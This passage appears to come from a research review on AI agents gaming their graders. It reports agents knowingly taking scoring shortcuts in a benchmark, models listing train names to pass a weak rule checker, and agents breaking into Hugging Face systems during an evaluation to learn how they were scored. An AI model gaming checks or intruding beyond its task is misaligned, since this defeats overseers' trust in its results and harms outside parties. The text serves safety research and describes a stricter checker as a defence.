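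Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 and several system cards as evidence that newer models reason about graders without special prompting. According to the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, a monitor of the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The system card for Fable 5, another Anthropic model, reports that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

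Capable agents often know when they are cheating. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that raised a public score but failed on hidden data. The agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Among runs that both judges classified as cheating, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time, so a developer can't assume that these agents cheat because they misunderstand the task. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

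The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had more serious consequences. OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wong and colleagues write that the agents were trying to get the answer key. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. On either account, the agents took harmful actions outside their task because of how it would be scored.

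The attack and the tests in *BAITBENCH* show that current agents can look for information about their scoring and act on it, and this ability makes a rarely used flaw in a judge dangerous. Both were evaluations, so no judge was rewarding the agents as they acted, and they don't show that training with language-model judges caused the behavior.

### A stricter checker that removed a shortcut

More capable reasoning can help a policy find shortcuts, but some shortcuts can still be avoided. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that explains which trains go east. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which labeled the trains correctly without giving a rule. A simple checker accepts both answers.

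GPT-5-mini took this shortcut more often at higher reasoning effort, with no cases at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models tested, there were 40 cases in the easier half of the tasks and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list to look like a rule.

The stricter checker renames every train and tests the answer again, so a rule about red cars still passes but a list of the old names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with each checker. The model trained with the simple checker increasingly earned rewards that the stricter checker would have denied. For the model trained with the stricter checker, the gap between the two checkers' results stayed near zero throughout training.

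This is good evidence that a developer can remove a known incentive to cheat instead of detecting the cheating afterwards. The fix also improves the product, because customers want rules that work on new trains. It was possible because the researchers could state exactly what should stay true when the names change. For the dizzy patient, a developer could change her name or the order of her symptoms and check that the advice stays the same, but a reply that leaves out the warning signs would always pass.
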